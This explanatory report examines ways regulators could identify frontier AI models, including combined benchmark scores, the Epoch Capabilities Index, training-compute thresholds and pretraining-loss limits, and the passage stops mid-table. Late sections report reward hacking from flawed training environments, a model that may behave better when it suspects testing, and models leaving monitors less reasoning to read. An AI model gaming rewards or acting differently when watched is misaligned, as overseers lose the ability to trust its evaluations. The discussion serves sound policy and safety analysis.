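With eight tests the chart would need eight dimensions, but the idea is the same. A computer looks for the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from model to model, and researchers report what share of the total variance it accounts for. If there are n tests on a common scale and every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

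share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For four unrelated tests this gives 25 percent, the share of a single test. For four tests with correlations of 0.6 it gives 70 percent. A share of 25 percent would therefore show no relationship among four tests, but it would be quite high for forty.

### Predicting strong models from weak ones

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) first used this method to forecast what models can do. Developers normally make such forecasts by training several sizes of the same model and extrapolating, which few outsiders can afford. Ruan and colleagues instead collected the results of 77 existing models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They found that the first component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three together for about 97 percent. The first was roughly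 a weighted average of all the tests, the second mostly reflected maths and coding, and the third mostly programming.

Within each family, the general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

S is the score, C is the compute, and θ and ν are constants that differ between families. Two developers can therefore use the same compute and end up with models of different ability, but the scores put all the families on one scale. An **observational scaling law** uses that scale to predict results on a harder task by fitting an S-shaped curve to results from models that researchers have already tested.

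To check such predictions, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models and forecast the results of 30 stronger ones. Earlier researchers had thought that models learned some of the tasks, such as three-digit subtraction, suddenly at a certain size. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts from training compute. In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and the predictions held up when they tested 20 new models that September. Using only weaker models, they also predicted how GPT-4 would do on two benchmarks for agents.

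That is good evidence that simple tests help predict performance on harder tasks, but most of the predictions used three components rather than one and weighted them separately for each task. Programming mattered a great deal in the predictions for agents. A regulator with only the first component would have less information for making these predictions.

### The proposal for the EU

The AI Act places heavier duties on developers whose models have **high-impact capabilities**, defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act doesn't name tests for identifying them. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest combining a model's results on a set of benchmarks into one score, the first principal component. They wrote the proposal as outside experts for the Commission's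 Joint Research Centre, and it is not the Commission's position. Vanschoren also wrote the study in favour of targeted safety tests, so he evidently sees the two approaches as complementary.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer ten-option questions on many academic subjects | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Answer science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 |
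| MATH-level-5 | Solve the hardest problems in a maths collection | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | 1.98 |
| SWE-Bench-verified (50 tasks) | Fix problems in real software, as an agent | Not included |
| MLE-Bench-lite | Do machine-learning engineering, as an agent | Not included |

A benchmark belongs in the basket if developers generally accept it, it is public and it covers something the others don't. It should also need little money and labour, which Hobbhahn and colleagues take to mean roughly $1,000 to run and three days' work for one skilled person.

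Most models would not have to take every test. A developer would start with MMLU-Pro and could stop if the model scored below 65 percent. GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would come next, with cut-offs of 40 and 45 percent. Only models that passed those would take the remaining tests, including the two agent benchmarks, which cost the most. The percentages are illustrative.

To get the weights, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models and took the first component, which accounted for 69 percent of the variance. The resulting formula, with each test score written as a fraction, is

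score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × L + 1.98 × H − 5.25

M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

They set the cut-off at 0.99 because that was the score of GPT-4o, their reference model. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached it. The choice of GPT-4o was arbitrary, and they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic reference by July 2025. The regulator would pick the reference model, and that choice would determine how many developers come under the heavier duties.

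All four tests contribute almost equally to the component, between 23 and 26 percent each. Dividing each contribution by the spread of scores on that test gives a point on GPQA-diamond more weight, because the 33 models' scores were closer together there. The weights do not reflect a judgement that science matters most.

This also means that a botched test run can affect every model's score. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, repeatedly hit its token limit before it could answer. It scored 23 percent on HumanEval and ranked 31st of 33. Its low score widened the spread of HumanEval results, which helped lower the test's weight for every other model. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge the fault and present the exercise as a proof of concept. They also offer a simpler version, close to a plain average of the four scores, which they expect to lose very little accuracy.

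### A model just below the line

Suppose a new model scores 72 percent on MMLU-Pro, 55 percent on GPQA-diamond, and 60 percent on each of the other two tests. Its score is

2.60 × 0.72 + 3.27 × 0.55 + 2.30 × 0.60 + 1.98 × 0.60 − 5.25

= 1.872 + 1.7985 + 1.38 + 1.188 − 5.25 = 0.9885

The model scores just under 0.99, so its developer does not face the heavier duties. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond would add 0.0327 and raise the score to 1.0212, above the threshold.

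GPQA-diamond has about 200 questions, so one percentage point is about two answers. A difference that small could easily be luck, because the proposed procedure sets models to vary their wording and reasoning from run to run, and averaging three runs only reduces the effect. A regulator using the formula would need to allow a margin of error, or at least repeat the tests for models close to the cut-off.

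Rounding the weights also matters at this scale. With the two-decimal weights above, GPT-4o's results give a score of about 0.977, so the reference model would fail the test that Hobbhahn and colleagues based on it. They got 0.99 by using unrounded weights, which a regulator would have to publish.

The invented model is a much worse programmer than GPT-4o, which scored 90 percent on HumanEval, but its overall score is almost the same because it is better at science and maths. Any weighted sum lets a strength make up for a weakness, as the arithmetic mean does in the test for generality. That may be acceptable for a law about the most advanced models, but the regulator can't tell from the score which kind of model it is dealing with.

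Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking depends on the choice of tests by leaving out one test at a time. Kendall's tau between the new rankings and the original was 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. At 0.91, about one pair of models in 23 swaps order. This is robust enough to separate weak models from strong ones, and they call it robust enough for all practical purposes. But a swap between two models on either side of the cut-off would change which developer has to comply.

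### Scores near the ceiling

The maximum score, for a model with perfect results on all four tests, is 10.15 − 5.25 = 4.90. Leading models are now close to the maximum results on these tests. In early 2025 the top model in the example, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 3.11, with 95 percent in maths and 97 percent on HumanEval.

| Result on every test | Score |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 2.87 |
| 90 percent | 3.89 |
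| 95 percent | 4.39 |
| 100 percent | 4.90 |

All the progress since o3-mini has to fit into the remaining 1.8 points, although the 33 models in the example covered about seven points. The formula can still separate a leading model from a weak one, but it can no longer tell the most advanced models from those some way behind them, as the Act requires. A cut-off of 0.99 would now include many models that are nowhere near the frontier. Raising it to 4.4, for example, would make the decision depend on a handful of questions, some of which have wrong answers in the answer key.

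Hobbhahn and colleagues expected this. They suspected that by May 2025 HumanEval was saturated (so easy that it no longer distinguished the best models) and that MMLU-Pro was close. They want the regulator to review the tests and the cut-off every six months, and to drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. That rule seems too lenient, because a test on which the best three models get 97 percent would stay in use even though it would barely distinguish between them. The regulator could fix this by setting a lower ceiling to allow for faulty questions.

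Replacing tests also means changing the weights, so a 3.5 under the new formula isn't the same as a 3.5 under the old one. Each review would therefore require retesting the older models. Whether the threshold should move as models improve is a separate question.

### Developers who underperform on purpose

Developers usually want high scores because they use them to market their models, but a score that brings legal duties can give them a reason to sandbag. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider two ways a developer could do this. It could train the model to do worse, either on all the tests or on whichever one lowers the total most, or it could leave the model unchanged and run the tests badly, for example with poor prompts.

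They propose to address the first problem by forbidding developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical checks or whistleblowers might expose developers who did so anyway. The regulator could also keep some questions hidden and look for models that do much worse on the public questions than on the hidden ones. They would address the second problem by prescribing the test procedure in detail. If the regulator used the method a developer claimed to have used and got substantially better results, the regulator's results would count.

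They also rely on reputation, since a low public score makes a model look bad to customers. How well this works depends on how far the model scores above the threshold. A model that scored 95 percent on everything would have to lose about a third of its marks on every test to fall from 4.39 to below 0.99, and customers would notice. The model that scored 1.0212 would have to lose only one point on GPQA-diamond, a drop too small for customers to care about or for any statistical test to detect.

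Under the staged procedure, a developer could also avoid the later tests by getting its model below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro alone, so a regulator should be suspicious of a model that scores badly on that benchmark and well on all the others. The agent tests are harder to police because their results depend heavily on the scaffold. Hobbhahn and colleagues would require a minimum set of tools, including a command line and a code editor. A low score can also come from an honest mistake by the tester, as the DeepSeek-R1 result shows, so a regulator would have to rule that out before accusing anyone.

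### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index addresses the ceiling problem by linking easy and hard tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different exams. According to Epoch AI, the index combines 41 benchmarks, and a model can be scored without being tested on all of them.

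Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows the curve

expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope of the curve. ADeLe uses the same kind of curve, with 50 percent success where C equals D, but here a whole benchmark counts as one item with one difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ, so a model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

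Two models that never took the same test can be compared through a third that took both. Suppose one model gets 88 percent on an old test and 12 percent on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. By the formula, the model's capability is about 20 points above the old test's difficulty and 20 points below the new test's, so the new test is about 40 points harder. A model that gets half of the new test right is therefore about 40 points more capable than one that gets half of the old test right. In practice, Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from all the results it has.

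The score's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating the previous high of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a test with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 169, Fable 5.2 would score 62 percent and Astra 50 percent. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the five-point gap between the two models is about four months of progress.

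The index has no maximum, and a regulator can keep it useful by adding harder tests as they appear. It also includes estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A regulator could act on the second comparison with some confidence, but not on the first.

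An index value would be awkward to write into law, though, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores together, so a model's value can change when other models' results arrive. Epoch AI had earlier put GPT-6 Astra at 166. A limit of 168 would have excluded the model under that estimate and included it under the later one, even though the model itself had not changed. Some of the data also comes from developers' own reports, which may include only flattering results. Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. But it acknowledges that developers can tune models to well-known benchmarks, and it thinks makers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) may do so more aggressively.

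Critics also doubt that the size of a difference in scores is meaningful. Epoch AI says that, in principle, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps, as they do for IQ points. This objection matters little to a regulator who only wants to know which models are ahead, but it matters more if a rule depends on the distance between scores, for example by covering every model within ten points of the leader.

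### How much one number leaves out

The first component has explained less of the variance in newer data. Ruan and colleagues found that it explained nearly 80 percent, Hobbhahn and colleagues 69 percent, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* about half. The newer analysis used more varied tests, and adding tests usually lowers the share, so the decline doesn't prove that models are becoming more specialised. When Epoch AI compared its result with random data of the same shape, the first component was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

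The correlations also depend heavily on which models researchers include. Among children aged five to fifteen, those with bigger feet have bigger vocabularies, because both grow with age. Similarly, when the models span many years, benchmark scores correlate partly because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to correlate more strongly. A single score therefore works better for telling old or small models from current leading ones than for comparing leading models of the same year, where legal disputes are likely to arise.

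The number of abilities underlying language models' performance is unsettled. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study found three factors while another found only one.

The general dimension still appeared in Epoch AI's newer data, much of which came from reasoning models. But models that scored high on the second component were good at agentic tasks and comparatively bad at vision and maths, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as a sign of what Anthropic chose to work on.

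Models of a very different kind, such as the protein model ESM3, which cannot answer written exam questions, don't fit on the scale. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may also give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field.

### Models that are strong in one domain

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for maths and software engineering, using only the benchmarks in each field. The leading model differs between the two. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 in maths and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall (164) but higher in software engineering (167).

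Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, across most generations, Claude models did better at software engineering and worse at maths than their general scores would suggest. The maths gap may be closing, since the two most recent models in that analysis were within a point of their general scores. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) gave models 206 tasks in 11 professional domains. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also had a weak area, coming first overall but doing badly at software engineering.

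These differences are modest. Four points is about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace, so a model that is ordinary in one of these fields will soon have a successor that is better than ordinary. But developers care most about maths and software engineering, and the gaps could be larger in subjects they neglect.

### Predicting hacking, biology and agentic work

A general score provides mostly indirect evidence of hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to build a separate index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of that index, with about 15 sets of tests, and found Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skill, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was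 two to three months ahead of the trend.

This shows how saturated tests can hide a difference between models. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the older hacking benchmarks, so they looked about equally good until harder tests made the gap clear. The result doesn't show that a general score would have missed Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI compared the model with earlier hacking results, not with what its general ability would predict.

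A model can also be dangerous without leading the index. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Attackers previously needed considerable expertise or special access to frontier models to do this. A legal class that contains only the most advanced models could leave out a model like GLM 5.3, even if the general score ranks it accurately.

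The evidence for biology is much thinner. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that coding benchmarks would be of little use for judging a model's biological capabilities, yet three of their six benchmarks test coding or software skills. GPQA-diamond includes biology, but answering exam questions is a different skill from helping someone fix an experiment that keeps failing. For now, a regulator has no good reason to treat a middling general score as evidence that a model poses little biological weapons risk.

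The successful forecasts for GPT-4 suggest that ordinary tests predict agent benchmarks quite well, at least when programming gets enough weight. When the index was new, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that agents could complete. But a high rank doesn't mean that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

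### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the single dimension. The "deep" explanation is that one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because customers want models that can do everything and developers invest in improving each skill.

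The deep and contingent cases look nearly identical in benchmark data, but the difference matters a great deal to a regulator. In the deep case a general score would keep predicting dangerous skills, whereas in the contingent case it would fail as soon as a developer spent its money differently, for instance by training a model intensively for biology and neglecting other subjects.

The uneven results of Claude models slightly favour the contingent explanation. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also supports it, though they might spend as much even if that training carried over well to other tasks. Mythos Preview is evidence against it, because the model became very good at hacking without any training on security tasks. Both explanations are probably partly right, with training carrying over more between similar skills than between distant ones.

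Epoch AI suggests checking this with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has seen in training. A regulator could do the same for the skills it worries about. For example, it could commission a new, secret test of laboratory biology, give it to a few dozen models with known general scores, and see how well those scores predict the results.

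## Training compute and pretraining loss as substitutes for testing

Nobody can calculate a general capability score until a model has been trained and tested. By then the developer has spent its money and wants to release the model, and the model is already at risk of theft. A regulator might therefore prefer a measure available earlier. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, and they can measure pretraining loss after the first stage of training, before they teach the model to follow instructions or use tools. Neither figure depends on how well a tester prompts the model. Both are useful only if they correlate with the model's capabilities, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published data that let outsiders check how closely they do.

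### Counting the operations

The Commission's formula for training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each.

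Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Someone who doesn't know the number of tokens can start from the hardware instead. If 16,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 70 days, the total is

16,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 70 × 86,400 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵

To understate its compute, a developer would have to make both calculations match the lower figure, and buying chips and electricity on this scale leaves records.

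Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Llama-3.1-405B took nearly four times that many. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Llama-3.1-405B does not qualify. Both laws count operations beyond pretraining. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and SB 53 includes reinforcement learning and other later changes.

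### What the count misses

The most damaging objection is that better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure and an explanation from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that progress in algorithms has driven most of the recent growth in capability. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without slowing its own research and without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one model.

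SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so their definitions of a frontier model may already exclude some of the most capable models in the world. A few of these models might still exceed the threshold if the statutes count later training that McCandlish's figures omit, but a law meant for frontier models shouldn't depend on that difference to cover them.

Developers can also save compute by training a model on another model's outputs. In the scores that Burden and colleagues compiled, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, which learned from a stronger model's answers, beat Llama-3.1-405B. Alibaba, which made the model DeepSeek started from, reported using up to 18 trillion tokens for that family. The smaller model's training compute was therefore at most about

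6 × 14 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴

plus a little for the final stage. That is 25 times less than Llama's. Under recital 111, a regulator would add the operations the stronger model performed while it wrote the examples, but it isn't obvious that the regulator would add the much larger number that went into training the stronger model.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, because an operation spent on it may add much more or much less ability than one spent on pretraining. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes how OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of gains came from later training alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a broader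 shift away from ever larger pretraining runs. The EU and California count reinforcement learning operations, but a single total treats them the same as pretraining operations. The simple formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because a developer may not know at the outset how many attempts the model will need.

A count of training operations also leaves out the computing time used after training. The attacks on HAWK and AES, for example, each took roughly $100,000 worth of computing time.

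### Compute as a first filter

These objections carry less weight if regulators use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely. A compute threshold is easy to apply, and developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it. The AI Act also allows exceptions to its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A developer can argue that a model above it lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

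The Joint Research Centre also treats compute as one measure among several. In October 2025 it announced a collection of six outside studies, one of which, *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, covers compute. The collection also includes the proposals for measuring generality and high-impact capabilities by testing, and a study of a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. The centre says the work informed the Commission's guidelines.

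Most of the objections, however, concern dangerous models that the filter would miss, which is the more serious mistake at this stage. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations. That would bring many models back above the threshold, though perhaps not for long. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, developers need only a ninth as much after two years, so a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about two years of progress.

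### What pretraining loss measures

**Pretraining loss** avoids part of this problem because it measures a result of training and not the effort that went into it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. To measure the loss, researchers show it text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss on them is

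−(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8) / 3 = (0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223) / 3 ≈ 0.77

A better predictor that gave the second token a probability of 0.5 as well would have a loss of about 0.54. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. For the first model it is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so its predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

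Predicting text well can take a good deal of understanding. For instance, knowing what a computer program is for makes it easier to guess the next line. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Loss is also attractive to a regulator for practical reasons. Models don't max it out the way they max out benchmarks, and it might show that a model has become more capable in ways nobody has written a test for.

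A low loss doesn't guarantee correct answers, however. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it makes a mistake despite very low perplexity. It also shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. Suppose two models each make ten choices between two tokens. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.6 every time, so it gets every choice right with a loss of 0.51. The second gives the right token a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.4 once. It gets one choice wrong, but its loss is only 0.10 because it was very confident about the other nine.

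### The proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Developers had usually kept such figures secret. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from about 37 percent at 0.99 to 47 percent at 0.76. This apparently small increase separates an early chatbot from a model that produces original mathematics, so a regulator would have to take differences in the second decimal place seriously.

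Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and concedes that developers may not be testing for them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes at length a passage that sets out the proposal's two parts. By the time anyone first uses such models, developers would agree on how to evaluate them and how to challenge the safety arguments for them. Developers would also commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow.

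This is a plan for slowing development, whereas the EU and California use compute to decide which models a law covers. The measure has to be more accurate for this purpose, because a badly placed limit would stop a company from training its next model, or let it go ahead when it shouldn't.

Critics also questioned how useful the figure would be as a warning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who saw a loss of 0.70 would have reason to expect new capabilities, but wouldn't know whether to consult experts in biology or cryptography.

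### The change of pace in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses OpenAI measured for 13 models on unseen text from its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a later decline four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

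The rate matters for any limit. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761 on this text. The time to get from there to 0.70 is

(0.761 − 0.70) / 0.022 ≈ 2.8 years at the old rate

(0.761 − 0.70) / 0.156 ≈ 0.4 years at the new one

Regulators and companies would have plenty of time to negotiate a limit in the first case but less than five months in the second. By November, OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732.

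The same data has less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The loss would then have fallen quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and the decline might soon slow again. SemiAnalysis' account of OpenAI reusing one base model for 18 months fits this explanation well. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement was at fault, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI had tested them on code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change, but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out text.

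According to Techkoll, however, neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a matching change of pace in 2026. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, such as pages of written reasoning, and that OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between this skill and the quality of the base model. If OpenAI improved the use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025 and the base model in 2026, capability could have risen steadily while the loss stayed almost flat and then dropped. METR offers this only as a hypothesis.

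### Similar loss, different capability

On 4 December, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in return. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss is measured before reinforcement learning and so leaves it out. The table shows the cases that 机器之心 reports from Anthropic's charts, with scores from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

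| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights this comparison. GPT-4.5 is an even more awkward case for a limit on loss, because a limit of 0.89 would have stopped it but allowed o3, which is more capable.

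These are selected examples, and they come from a period when OpenAI was putting most of its effort into later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the general pattern in 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date:

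capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The constant c is the yearly gain in capability among models with equally good base models. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 percent range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of that gain would have continued with no improvement in loss. The formula accounted for 90 percent of the variation in capability. The results were similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text, which counts against Ord's suspicion.

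On these figures, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, and a cap would give developers a reason to put more work into everything it didn't cover. There is still clearly a substantial link between loss and capability, but loss works much better for comparing models with similar later training than for comparing models whose later training differs, such as GPT-4o and o3.

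### Making the loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game a limit. They would want a higher loss, and 机器之心 lists several ways to get one without weakening the finished model. For example, a developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective that competes with prediction, or leave a mismatch between the format of the test text and that of the training text. It could do any of these without intending to cheat. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a developer would lose almost nothing if its model's loss rose. To look weak on a capability index, by contrast, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

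Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that could never produce the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, yet it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a developer could very easily sabotage a model's result on a particular text. An auditor could look for such tricks by inspecting the training run, but that requires far more access than reading the loss.

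### More reinforcement learning

The third objection concerns how developers would respond to a cap. Kaplan expects them to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps quietly adding ordinary text prediction to that stage. Kaplan considers this more dangerous than better pretraining, because reinforcement learning amplifies any mistake in how the developer rewards the model. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a flaw in one of them can teach a model to seek high scores by improper means.

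As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Models with stronger base models scored better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, and it covers only four models from one company.

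OpenAI has the opposite concern. It found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors improve too. Both companies could be right about the risk they describe, in which case a cap on pretraining would reduce one risk and increase the other. Nobody has measured how large the increase would be relative to the reduction.

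Kaplan and some of OpenAI's critics also worry that, as Lorica notes, companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train, and then move faster once it ended. For this reason Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, would rather cap the compute that developers may use. A cap would also restrict the experiments behind new algorithms, whereas the thresholds in EU and Californian law only classify finished models. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track it together with capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

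### Tokens of different sizes

The reported losses of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 (0.237) aren't directly comparable, because the companies used different texts and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower.

Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 120 for each. One model divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200:

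120 / 130 ≈ 0.92

120 / 200 = 0.60

A limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second developer but let the first train much further. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference. If the passage has 600 characters, both models have a loss of 0.20 per character. Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind. Davidmanheim objected that a company seeking a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment wasn't hard to make and that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal.

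Agreeing on the text is probably harder. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which it can't easily share with competitors. Public text soon ends up in training data, and a model that has memorised a passage will predict it very well. A neutral body could keep collecting text newer than the models' training data, which is the only kind Ivanov used. Developers would then have to let that body run their base models, which they don't normally release.

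### Choosing between the two

| | Training compute | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
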